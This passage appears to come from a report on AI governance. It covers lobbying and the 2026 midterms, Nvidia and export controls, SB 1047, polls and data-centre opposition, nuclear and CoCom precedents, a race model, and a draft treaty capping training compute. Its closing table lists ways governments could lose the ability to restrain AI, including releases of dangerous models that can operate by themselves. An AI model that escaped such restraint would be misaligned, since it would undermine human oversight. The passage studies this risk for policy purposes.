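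The Democrats backed by Public First won, and four of the five Republicans it backed lost. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will sit in Congress. Every candidate that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost.

These records provide little evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats won 11 of the 12 general-election races that Gage names for the two main networks, so someone who knew only the candidates' parties could have predicted nearly all the results.

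Win rates can overstate a group's influence on elections. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million spent by crypto and AI groups on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that was crypto money, so it is weak evidence about AI.

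Persuading voters about AI does not seem to have been the aim of the advertisements. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Even when a candidate will win anyway, such advertisements can earn a future legislator's gratitude, and the attacks on Bores could scare others away from sponsoring a similar bill.

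Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for Transformer the morning after the November vote, that the result will make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's groups. Hashim doesn't think AI decided many votes, but expects a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models.

That forecast looks optimistic. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives the Democrats 256 House seats and 55 in the Senate. They would need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, partly because AI companies will tone down their opposition. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies under investigation, also expects more legislation, but puts hearings,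 document requests and subpoenas first.

### Nvidia and sales to China

Of the AI industry's lobbying campaigns, Nvidia's on export controls seems to have achieved the most for the money spent. Nvidia attacked the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as it came out in January 2025, arguing that worldwide licensing would weaken American competitiveness. Within a year, the Trump administration had abandoned the rule and agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, and later to sell the H200 there too. By then Congress had also dropped the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had opposed.

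The timing doesn't fit the simple explanation that lobbying money bought these decisions. Nvidia spent $620,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, when the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. OpenAI's for-profit company spent the same amount that quarter. Nvidia's spending tripled to $1.9 million in the third quarter, but the rule was already gone, and the H20 decision came in the first weeks of that quarter. Axios noted in July 2025 that Nvidia was winning in Washington while spending less than other technology giants.

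Personal access to the president probably mattered more. Jensen Huang met Trump repeatedly, and Transformer reported that Trump cited a call with Huang as one reason for not sending the National Guard to San Francisco. A company with that kind of access needs lobbyists less. Huang also gave assurances directly relevant to the policy. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he used to say with certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. When questioned about Megaspeed in December 2026, he mostly said "I do not recall" or "I don't know".

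Trump may have had other reasons for these decisions. Allied governments and other technology companies disliked the Diffusion Rule, some of Trump's advisers wanted China to depend on American chips, and the H200 deal brought the government a 25% tariff. Nvidia's lobbying has also failed at times. The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 despite Huang's efforts, BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, and the chip measures made it into the text of the defence bill even though Nvidia had lobbied against them.

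Still, even a small chance of influence would justify the expense. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the Chinese sales that Nvidia lost to export controls at about $50 billion. Its 2025 lobbying budget was

$4.9 million ÷ $50 billion ≈ 0.01%

of that. If lobbying raised the chance of recovering those sales by even one percentage point, the expected revenue would be about 100 times the cost. A company in this position would be foolish not to lobby, so the fact that it does says almost nothing about whether lobbying works.

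### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

The record is clearer for California's SB 1047, because companies put their demands in public letters and the legislature published each draft. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it, which they did on August 15.

| Anthropic's request | Bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| No new state regulator for frontier models | The regulator is gone |
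| Penalties only after harm, not for inadequate precautions beforehand | The attorney general can still ask a court to stop dangerous conduct, but has much less power to seek penalties before harm |
| Courts should consider the quality of a developer's safety plan | Developers must take "reasonable care", and the plan's quality counts |

Wiener said that the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. On August 21 Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. Evidence of influence is rarely stronger than a written request, a matching change three weeks later and an acknowledgement from the sponsor. But Anthropic wasn't the only one asking for changes. Start-up founders had complained about criminal penalties for false statements, and the amendments removed those too.

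The evidence that lobbying influenced the veto is much weaker. OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the day of Amodei's letter, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. But Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, and no published document shows that the companies changed his mind. The difference matters for compute governance because the checks on large cloud customers survived the amendments that Anthropic won and disappeared only with the veto.

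New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course, though less of it is documented. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that several large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy in the state since 2023, and that Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025. The December 2025 amendments may have been a response to the companies, or Governor Hochul may have wanted New York's rules to match California's.

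### Who in the industry wants what

AI companies disagree on most of these rules. Anthropic supports export controls and endorsed SB 53. In the second quarter of 2026, it lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia wants to sell more chips abroad. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and OpenAI have opposed separate state rules.

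These positions mostly follow the companies' interests. Export controls take customers away from Nvidia but help Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors. Amazon and Microsoft, among the largest American chip buyers, supported the GAIN AI Act's priority for American customers. Investors with stakes in many young companies have reason to fear any rule that might one day apply to those companies.

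Commercial interests don't fully explain AI companies' positions on regulation. Anthropic's support for regulation contributed to a public quarrel with David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, while the company was seeking government business. Google, which also competes with Chinese developers, has not campaigned for safety laws in the same way. Anthropic's founders may believe what they say about the risks, even if that belief is also profitable.

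The split helps supporters of compute governance, because legislators who want to restrict chip exports can find allies among large American companies. It helps much less with a cap on training, which would restrict Anthropic along with everyone else.

### The case against new rules

The industry's most common complaint is that a patchwork of state laws makes compliance difficult. The complaint has some merit, since California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and Illinois will add audits. But a company can usually comply with all three states' laws by meeting the strictest requirements, and the New York amendments made the laws more alike. The complaint is a much better argument for a single federal standard than for banning state laws without replacing them.

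A second argument is that regulation will let China win. Its strength depends on the rule. If compliance with a disclosure law used up resources worth 1% of a developer's compute, the delay, at the 15-fold annual rate of progress used earlier, would be

log(1 ÷ 0.99) ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.004 years

or less than two days. A rule that halved its compute would cost about three months, a large part of the current American lead. Competition with China is therefore a poor argument against safety frameworks and a serious one against caps that bind only American companies. It also sits awkwardly with Nvidia's position, since selling China better chips would shrink the same lead.

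The third argument is that start-ups can't afford large legal departments. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid most of this problem through their $500 million revenue threshold. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly, because many build on models that larger companies give away, and those companies might stop if a law made them liable for what others did with a model. The August amendments to SB 1047 were meant to limit this risk by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model.

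### Do large developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it limits competition. An AI developer could keep competitors out by supporting requirements with high fixed costs. A safety programme costing $5 million a year would take 1% of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $500 million, but about 0.01% of Anthropic's at its May 2026 rate.

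The laws that have passed don't fit the charge very well. Companies below the revenue threshold are exempt from the main duties, which fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. A company trying to shut out start-ups would have wanted a lower threshold. A licensing system would be easier to abuse, especially if the government kept its criteria secret and relied on established developers to design the tests. Requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would also favour companies that keep their weights private, because a developer can't shut down copies that others have downloaded.

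Critics on the left make nearly the opposite complaint. The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies presented themselves in 2023 as worried about safety and in favour of regulation, then treated regulation as a threat to innovation once the politics changed. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and two years later the company was opposing state rules. If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to block its rivals, it should have kept asking for it. More likely, it never expected the request to do it much harm.

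### Why spending doesn't prove influence

Political scientists have studied the link between lobbying money and results for decades and found it surprisingly weak. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found little relation between the resources on each side and who won. One reason was that wealthy interests often opposed each other, as they now do over chip exports. Another was that most proposals failed regardless of who supported them, because blocking a change is much easier than making one.

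This asymmetry fits the record on AI. Companies opposed to SB 1047 needed only a governor's veto, but to override state laws they need Congress to pass legislation, and they have repeatedly failed to get it. In the first half of 2025, while Congress considered a ban on enforcing state AI laws, eight technology companies spent a record $36 million on lobbying, according to Minkin (2025). The Senate still rejected the ban. In Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Hashim admits having said, less than a day before the ban collapsed, that AI safety advocates kept losing every major policy fight.

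Spending is also a bad measure of influence because companies spend more when they are in trouble. Anthropic's lobbying grew quickly while it was clashing with the administration. A simple comparison of spending and outcomes could make such a company's lobbying look ineffective, even if the company would have done worse without it. The same comparison could also overstate influence. Hall and Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research and drafting. If so, money goes to legislators who already planned to vote the industry's way, and their votes would look bought even if nobody had changed sides.

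The best evidence is about donors' access to officials. In a field experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group said that the attendees were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them as when it described them only as constituents. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed votes.

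Barnett lists AI companies' influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, because it could make society more dependent on AI and states more likely to refuse international inspections. But Barnett considers this influence reversible, unlike algorithmic progress. The November elections support that view a little, since a network that launched with around $100 million could not protect its candidates from an unfavourable year.

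Investigations may soon provide better evidence of industry influence than spending totals do. Democrats have begun examining the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China, and WilmerHale expects them to ask whether political or industry pressure influenced it. From January they will be able to subpoena the correspondence. If it shows what Nvidia asked for and how officials responded, the H200 decision could be traced as closely as the amendments to SB 1047.

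## Opinion polls and local opposition to data centres

Polls are the main evidence of voters' views, and they show that most Americans want AI to slow down and the government to do more about it. Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but opponents of data centres have had much quicker results in their own towns.

### What Americans say about AI

In late September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. In that poll, 64% said it was too fast and 8% too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. In February, 63% had also said too fast in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, although Pew let people answer "not sure" as well. The exact wording therefore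 seems to matter little here.

Quinnipiac University asked adults that September how concerned they were that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. People can worry about an event they think unlikely, so these 73% don't necessarily expect a catastrophe. When asked what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

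Writing for Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of random samples of US adults in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

| Survey | Sample | Dates in 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3,488 | June 22–28 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% chose a middle answer |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 3,270 | May 4–11 | View of AI, with a middle answer | 9% positive |
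| Quinnipiac | 1,397 | March 19–23 | More harm or more good | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | June 16–July 19 | View of AI | More negative than positive |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and the *Washington Post* | 2,545 | October 9–13 | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

The share with a positive view ranges from 9% to 34%, largely because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, but the direction is the same in every poll. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, while Pew found 3% using a random panel.

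### Does support for regulation hold up when it has a cost?

It is easy to support safety when a poll mentions no drawback. Quinnipiac mentioned one, and 86% of respondents still wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". When asked to choose, 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% did the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

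An experiment found a weaker preference. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers assigned these features at random, they could measure how much each one changed people's choices. Proposals that aimed at safety did 12 percentage points better, so people chose them about 56% of the time. In roughly half of the pairs, though, both proposals would have had the same aim. If p is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

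0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × p = 56%

and p is 62%. That is a clear majority but a long way from 81%. The preference was among the strongest in the United States, and it was weaker among respondents with high education, high income and professional jobs, who probably resemble the people writing the rules.

Neither of these tests mentioned the risk of falling behind China, but an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters did. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But the pollster, Change Research, asked everyone the same question, so the result can't show how much mentioning China reduced support. An earlier survey by the same firm found that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead. In June, 54% of Republicans called that lead important, compared with 34% of Democrats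 (Pew Research Center, 2026). An argument about China could therefore split the majority that favours stricter rules once a bill is under debate and both sides are advertising.

Support also depends on what the rule is. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The sample came from the kind of volunteer panel that Roser excludes, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but margins this large probably reflect real opinion. They suggest that most voters would support a cap on training if the alternative were no regulation, but would prefer a milder rule.

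### Why majorities haven't produced a federal law

Majority support is often not enough in American politics. In 2013, around 90% of Americans supported background checks for more gun sales, but a bill to require them got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Unlike most supporters, the bill's opponents cared enough to choose candidates on that issue alone.

AI has had the same problem of low salience, meaning few people base their vote on it. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, lists the cost of groceries and petrol, corruption and immigration enforcement among voters' concerns in the November elections. Voters who did care about AI could not easily tell which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A Fox News poll also found that 63% of registered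 voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

The economist Mancur Olson described the other obstacle in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a policy costs a few companies a lot and benefits everyone else a little, the companies organise and the public doesn't. An AI developer can afford lobbyists to follow every amendment to a bill, while a voter who gains only a slightly lower risk of disaster has little reason to read it.

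Data centres partly reverse this. People near a proposed site bear its noise, traffic and sometimes air pollution, and they already see each other at local schools and council meetings. They also have a specific decision to contest on a fixed date, which is rare in national AI policy.

### Electricity bills and the change in 2026

Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March, while views of AI's effect on the country stayed about the same. The level of opposition is uncertain, because Quinnipiac had found 65% in March, when Annenberg's figure was 49%. Quinnipiac asked about an "AI data center", which may explain some of the gap. The rise is more reliable than either figure because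 it comes from two surveys by the same organisation.

Electricity costs are the most common complaint. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% cited them and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Even a small increase in energy bills reduces support. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a local data centre, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50.

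Whether data centres raise bills depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. Utilities spread the cost of power lines and plants over all their customers, so when there is capacity to spare, a large new customer can lower everyone else's share. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where demand had grown most since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. When capacity is short, new demand pushes up the price that everyone pays. The independent monitor of PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, attributed $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost of one capacity auction to data centres. Both findings can be right, but PJM's is a better guide to the next few years because spare capacity is running out.

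Candidates took up the issue. Ruddock reports that in Georgia, where electricity bills had become contentious, Democrats won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996. In Texas, the Democrat who won the Senate race had called for ending the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, worth a projected $3.3 billion.

### Moratoria and ballot measures

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres on November 3, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock counts 13 states, perhaps by including votes held earlier in the year. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that the industry won only one measure, in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of all voters supported restrictions. In Ohio, ten cities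 and villages backed by one campaign group all amended their charters to restrict large data centres, several with more than 70% of the vote.

The 77% isn't representative of the country, because citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so the votes took place where opposition was already organised. The measures also differ in scope and legal force. Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes outright bans and limits on megawatts, but also zoning disputes over single sites and non-binding advisory questions.

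State action could matter far more. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres during 2026, according to Annenberg. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on construction. Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Several leading developers plan sites of 5 gigawatts or more in Texas, so a long pause there would affect frontier AI more than all the Ohio votes combined. But a campaign promise is weak evidence that a pause will happen, because a governor will weigh the tax revenue and construction jobs differently from a candidate.

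### Counting the blocked projects

The best-known tally of opposition to data centres comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs that tracks local disputes using public sources. It found that opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It reported $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. Residents usually objected over electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of open land.

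These totals are hard to convert into lost computing power. If the announced values include the chips, $98 billion at the earlier estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt is

98 ÷ 38 ≈ 2.6 GW

and if they leave the computing hardware out, at $12 billion per gigawatt, it is about 8 GW. Either would be a large amount for three months, when SemiAnalysis expected 21 GW of new American data centres in the whole of 2026. But the count combines dead projects with late ones, and some of them would have failed anyway for lack of money or power. It also ends in mid-2025, before the sharpest rise in opposition.

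### Stopped, or moved next door?

In September 2025, Google withdrew a proposal to build a data centre on 468 acres in south-east Indianapolis, minutes before the council was due to vote on it. Residents had objected to its likely use of water and electricity. They kept the data centre out of their neighbourhood, but Google could still build the same capacity elsewhere.

Microsoft seems to have responded to local opposition in Wisconsin by moving its plans to a neighbouring village. In October 2025 it dropped a plan for 244 acres in the village of Caledonia after local protests, and said it would look for another site in the area. Three months later neighbouring Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft is building its Fairwater site, approved plans for 15 more of the company's data centres. Microsoft might have wanted those buildings anyway, so the approval doesn't prove that they replaced the Caledonia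 project. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council unanimously refused in August 2025 to annex the land for a project called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, continued under the county's rules and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.

Local vetoes are a poor way to limit frontier AI because a developer needs only a few willing places. Applied Digital has been building a 280-megawatt campus near the small town of Harwood, enough to power five of the 10^26 FLOP training runs described in the first section at once, at about 49 megawatts each. Mahoney traces much of the national movement against data centres to the campaign against xAI's pollution in Memphis, yet xAI's Colossus 2 there is now the second-largest operating AI site in the world.

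Delay may also be hiding the effect of local opposition so far. Because construction takes so long, projects that towns rejected in 2026 would mostly have opened between 2027 and 2029. SemiAnalysis's stable construction forecasts for 2026 are therefore little evidence of how much those rejections matter. If enough states block new data centres at the same time, developers will have to pay more for worse sites or build abroad, where American regulators have less control over the chips.

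### Does local resistance help AI regulation?

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, arguing that it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. On this view, data centres give people who are uneasy about AI something they can vote on, and legislators who see incumbents lose over electricity bills will be less willing to do the industry favours. The coalition against data centres also crosses party lines, and AI safety campaigners need support from both parties to get a bill through the Senate.

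The main reason for doubt is that most of the complaints have little to do with how AI behaves, so a company can answer them without making its models safer. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise other customers' bills. If such promises work, the opposition and the political pressure it creates may shrink. Some of the complaints are also weak. In *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* (2025), the writer Andy Masley argued that data centres use little water compared with farming and many other industries. Campaigners who rely on the water argument risk losing credibility when they make stronger ones.

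Many local organisers would reject the idea that they are a distraction from AI safety. Mahoney describes Black environmental groups that have fought polluting industry for generations and want a say in whether such facilities come to their communities. They are concerned about pollution and bills, and would not see a law on catastrophic risk as a victory if it left the turbines running.

When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and a ban, 57% chose the ban and 21% the data centre. When the data centre came with AI safety requirements and job protections, 38% chose the ban and 47% the data centre. Some opponents would apparently accept a data centre in exchange for rules on AI, but the question combined safety with worker retraining, so the result can't show which of them changed people's minds. A state could test this by making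 its tax exemptions conditional on safety reporting by the companies that use the chips. Local opposition over land and electricity would then lead to a modest form of compute governance, and the exemption would give the developer a reason to accept it.

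## Historical comparisons and models of international limits

A state can attach safety conditions to its own tax exemptions, but it cannot bind a developer in another country. Governments have never tried an international limit on AI compute, so the evidence on whether one would work comes from past controls on other technologies and from simple models of how rival states behave.

### Enriched uranium and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

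The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate disarmament.

The treaty relies on the scarcity of enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while most power reactors need 3–5% and bombs usually need about 90%. Enriching uranium to these levels takes thousands of centrifuges, which few countries can build. The IAEA assumes that 25 kg of this isotope in highly enriched uranium could be enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the diversion of that amount within a month. A separate group of supplier countries coordinates export licences for nuclear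 equipment.

The controls have failed badly at times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the IAEA learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Still, only nine countries had nuclear weapons by 2025, whereas President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. American security guarantees probably helped, since they gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb.

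AI chips resemble centrifuges in that few firms can make them, but the comparison fails on the quantity that matters. Physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by perhaps threefold a year. If uranium behaved the same way, the 25 kg would shrink in ten years to

25,000 g ÷ 3^10 ≈ 0.4 g

and no inspector could keep track of it. Reactor fuel also needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, whereas a chip that answers customers' questions can train a new model the same afternoon.

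The NPT also rested on a different political bargain, since it let the leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, while a limit on frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders. The treaties that cut American and Soviet arsenals are a better precedent, and Barnett cites them as proof that deeply distrustful rivals can accept intrusive inspections. They also show how such inspections can end. New START, the last of these treaties, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

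### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It restricted weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian products with military uses, such as computers, precision machine tools and chipmaking equipment. The bloc could make most of these civilian products itself, but its versions were usually worse than Western ones and came later.

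CoCom had no inspectors and no treaty. Each member licensed its own exports. A committee in Paris considered exceptions, which any member could veto, so countries that wanted to trade had an incentive to interpret the rules loosely. Britain abandoned the stricter list for China in 1957, and others followed. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled equipment for milling submarine propellers. Soviet intelligence also ran a large programme to steal and secretly buy Western technology.

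The arrangement nevertheless lasted until 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Soviet computing fell far behind, but central planning and a decision to copy IBM's machines would have held it back anyway. The controls also cost the countries that imposed them. *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a National Academy of Sciences panel report, estimated that American export controls had cost the US economy $9.3 billion in 1985.

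CoCom resembles today's chip controls much more closely than the NPT does. Its history suggests that allies can delay a rival for decades despite serious leaks, if they agree on who the rival is. But China is a huge customer of Western chipmakers and dominates the supply of rare earths, whereas the Soviet bloc bought little from the West and supplied few things the West could not do without. Chinese engineers can also rent American computers in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, which Soviet engineers could not do. CoCom provides no evidence that a worldwide cap would work, because it never limited what its members built for themselves.

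### Two states in a race

Game theory can show what an agreement between rivals would need to hold. Suppose states A and B each choose between racing towards more powerful AI and holding back. If only one races, it gains a decisive lead worth 10 points and the other gets 2. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 6 points, minus 2 for the expense of racing, which leaves 4. If both hold back, each gets 6. In the table, A's score comes first.

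| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

A scores higher by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 4, although both would get 6 if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side would still score higher by breaking the promise.

Inspections can. Let d be the chance that B catches A cheating early enough to start racing too, which leaves A with 4 instead of 10. Let s be the cost to A of any sanctions. Cheating does not pay if

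10 × (1 − d) + (4 − s) × d < 6

which means that d must be greater than 4 ÷ (6 + s). Without sanctions, the chance of detection has to exceed 67%. Sanctions that cost 2 points reduce this to 50%, and sanctions that cost 6 points reduce it to 33%. Strong penalties can therefore make up for mediocre inspections, provided that the cheater believes the other side will impose them.

Detection is useful only if it comes in time. A hidden cluster could finish the 10^26 FLOP run from the first section in 100 days, so an annual inspection might find it after the model was trained. False alarms could also end an agreement. If there is a 5% chance each year that a mistaken accusation destroys the agreement, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

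The answer changes if leaders fear the technology itself. Suppose that any race, even by one state, carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that both states value at −X. Racing alone is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × X

which is less than 6 once X exceeds 30. Beyond that point neither state wants to race if the other holds back. But if one races, the other still does better by racing too, so each needs reassurance. At X = 50, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 47% likely to do the same. Inspectors have an easier job here, because they are reassuring states that want to comply instead of catching states that want to cheat.

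These scores are invented, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model does show that disagreements about a treaty should focus on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be and how quickly inspectors could find a violation. It leaves out companies and third countries. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams that can gain speed by neglecting safety. In that model, the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about each other's progress, so sharing information may not calm a race.

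### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for mutual restraint comes from MIRI, whose researchers think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and governed by an executive council, which would at first consist of those two countries.

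| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. It would prohibit new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but people could keep using existing models.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. The coalition would find existing chips through mandatory reports, intelligence work and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until better technical checks were ready. At the 40% efficiency assumed in the first section, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24. A secret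 project that used only clusters of this size would have to link about 1,800 of them to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days.

The low threshold gives the coalition a margin for error, since a model trained at the limit would use a hundredth of the compute of a 10^26 run. But efficiency gains would use up that margin in about four years at 3-fold a year, or in two years at 10-fold a year. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Officials would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The halt could last decades. The coalition would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and could go on to disrupt their AI projects.

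The proposal acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose the benefits of better AI, and inspections could leak secrets. It also acknowledges that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggests starting with transparency measures. In terms of the race model, the plan depends on leaders coming to see a catastrophe as likely and extremely bad, which might remove much of the resistance to inspections. Otherwise, the plan would need a very high chance of detecting violations at sites that armies and intelligence agencies would not want to open.

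Other drafts borrow more directly from existing treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency like the IAEA that could lower the compute limit as algorithms improve, and export controls on countries that don't join. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest lowering the limit whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with less compute. That would keep the limit up to date, but each reduction would come only after someone had shown that the old limit was too high.

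States may also leave a treaty's powers unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 28 years in force.

### Which losses of control are permanent?

In an analysis published in August 2026, Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI proposal, identifies 15 ways such an agreement could become impossible by the time governments want one, and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

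| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; they can't track new production | – |
| Compute thresholds | – | Distributed training improves; limits on research fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need less training compute |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate by itself |
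| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement lack credibility | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among states | – |

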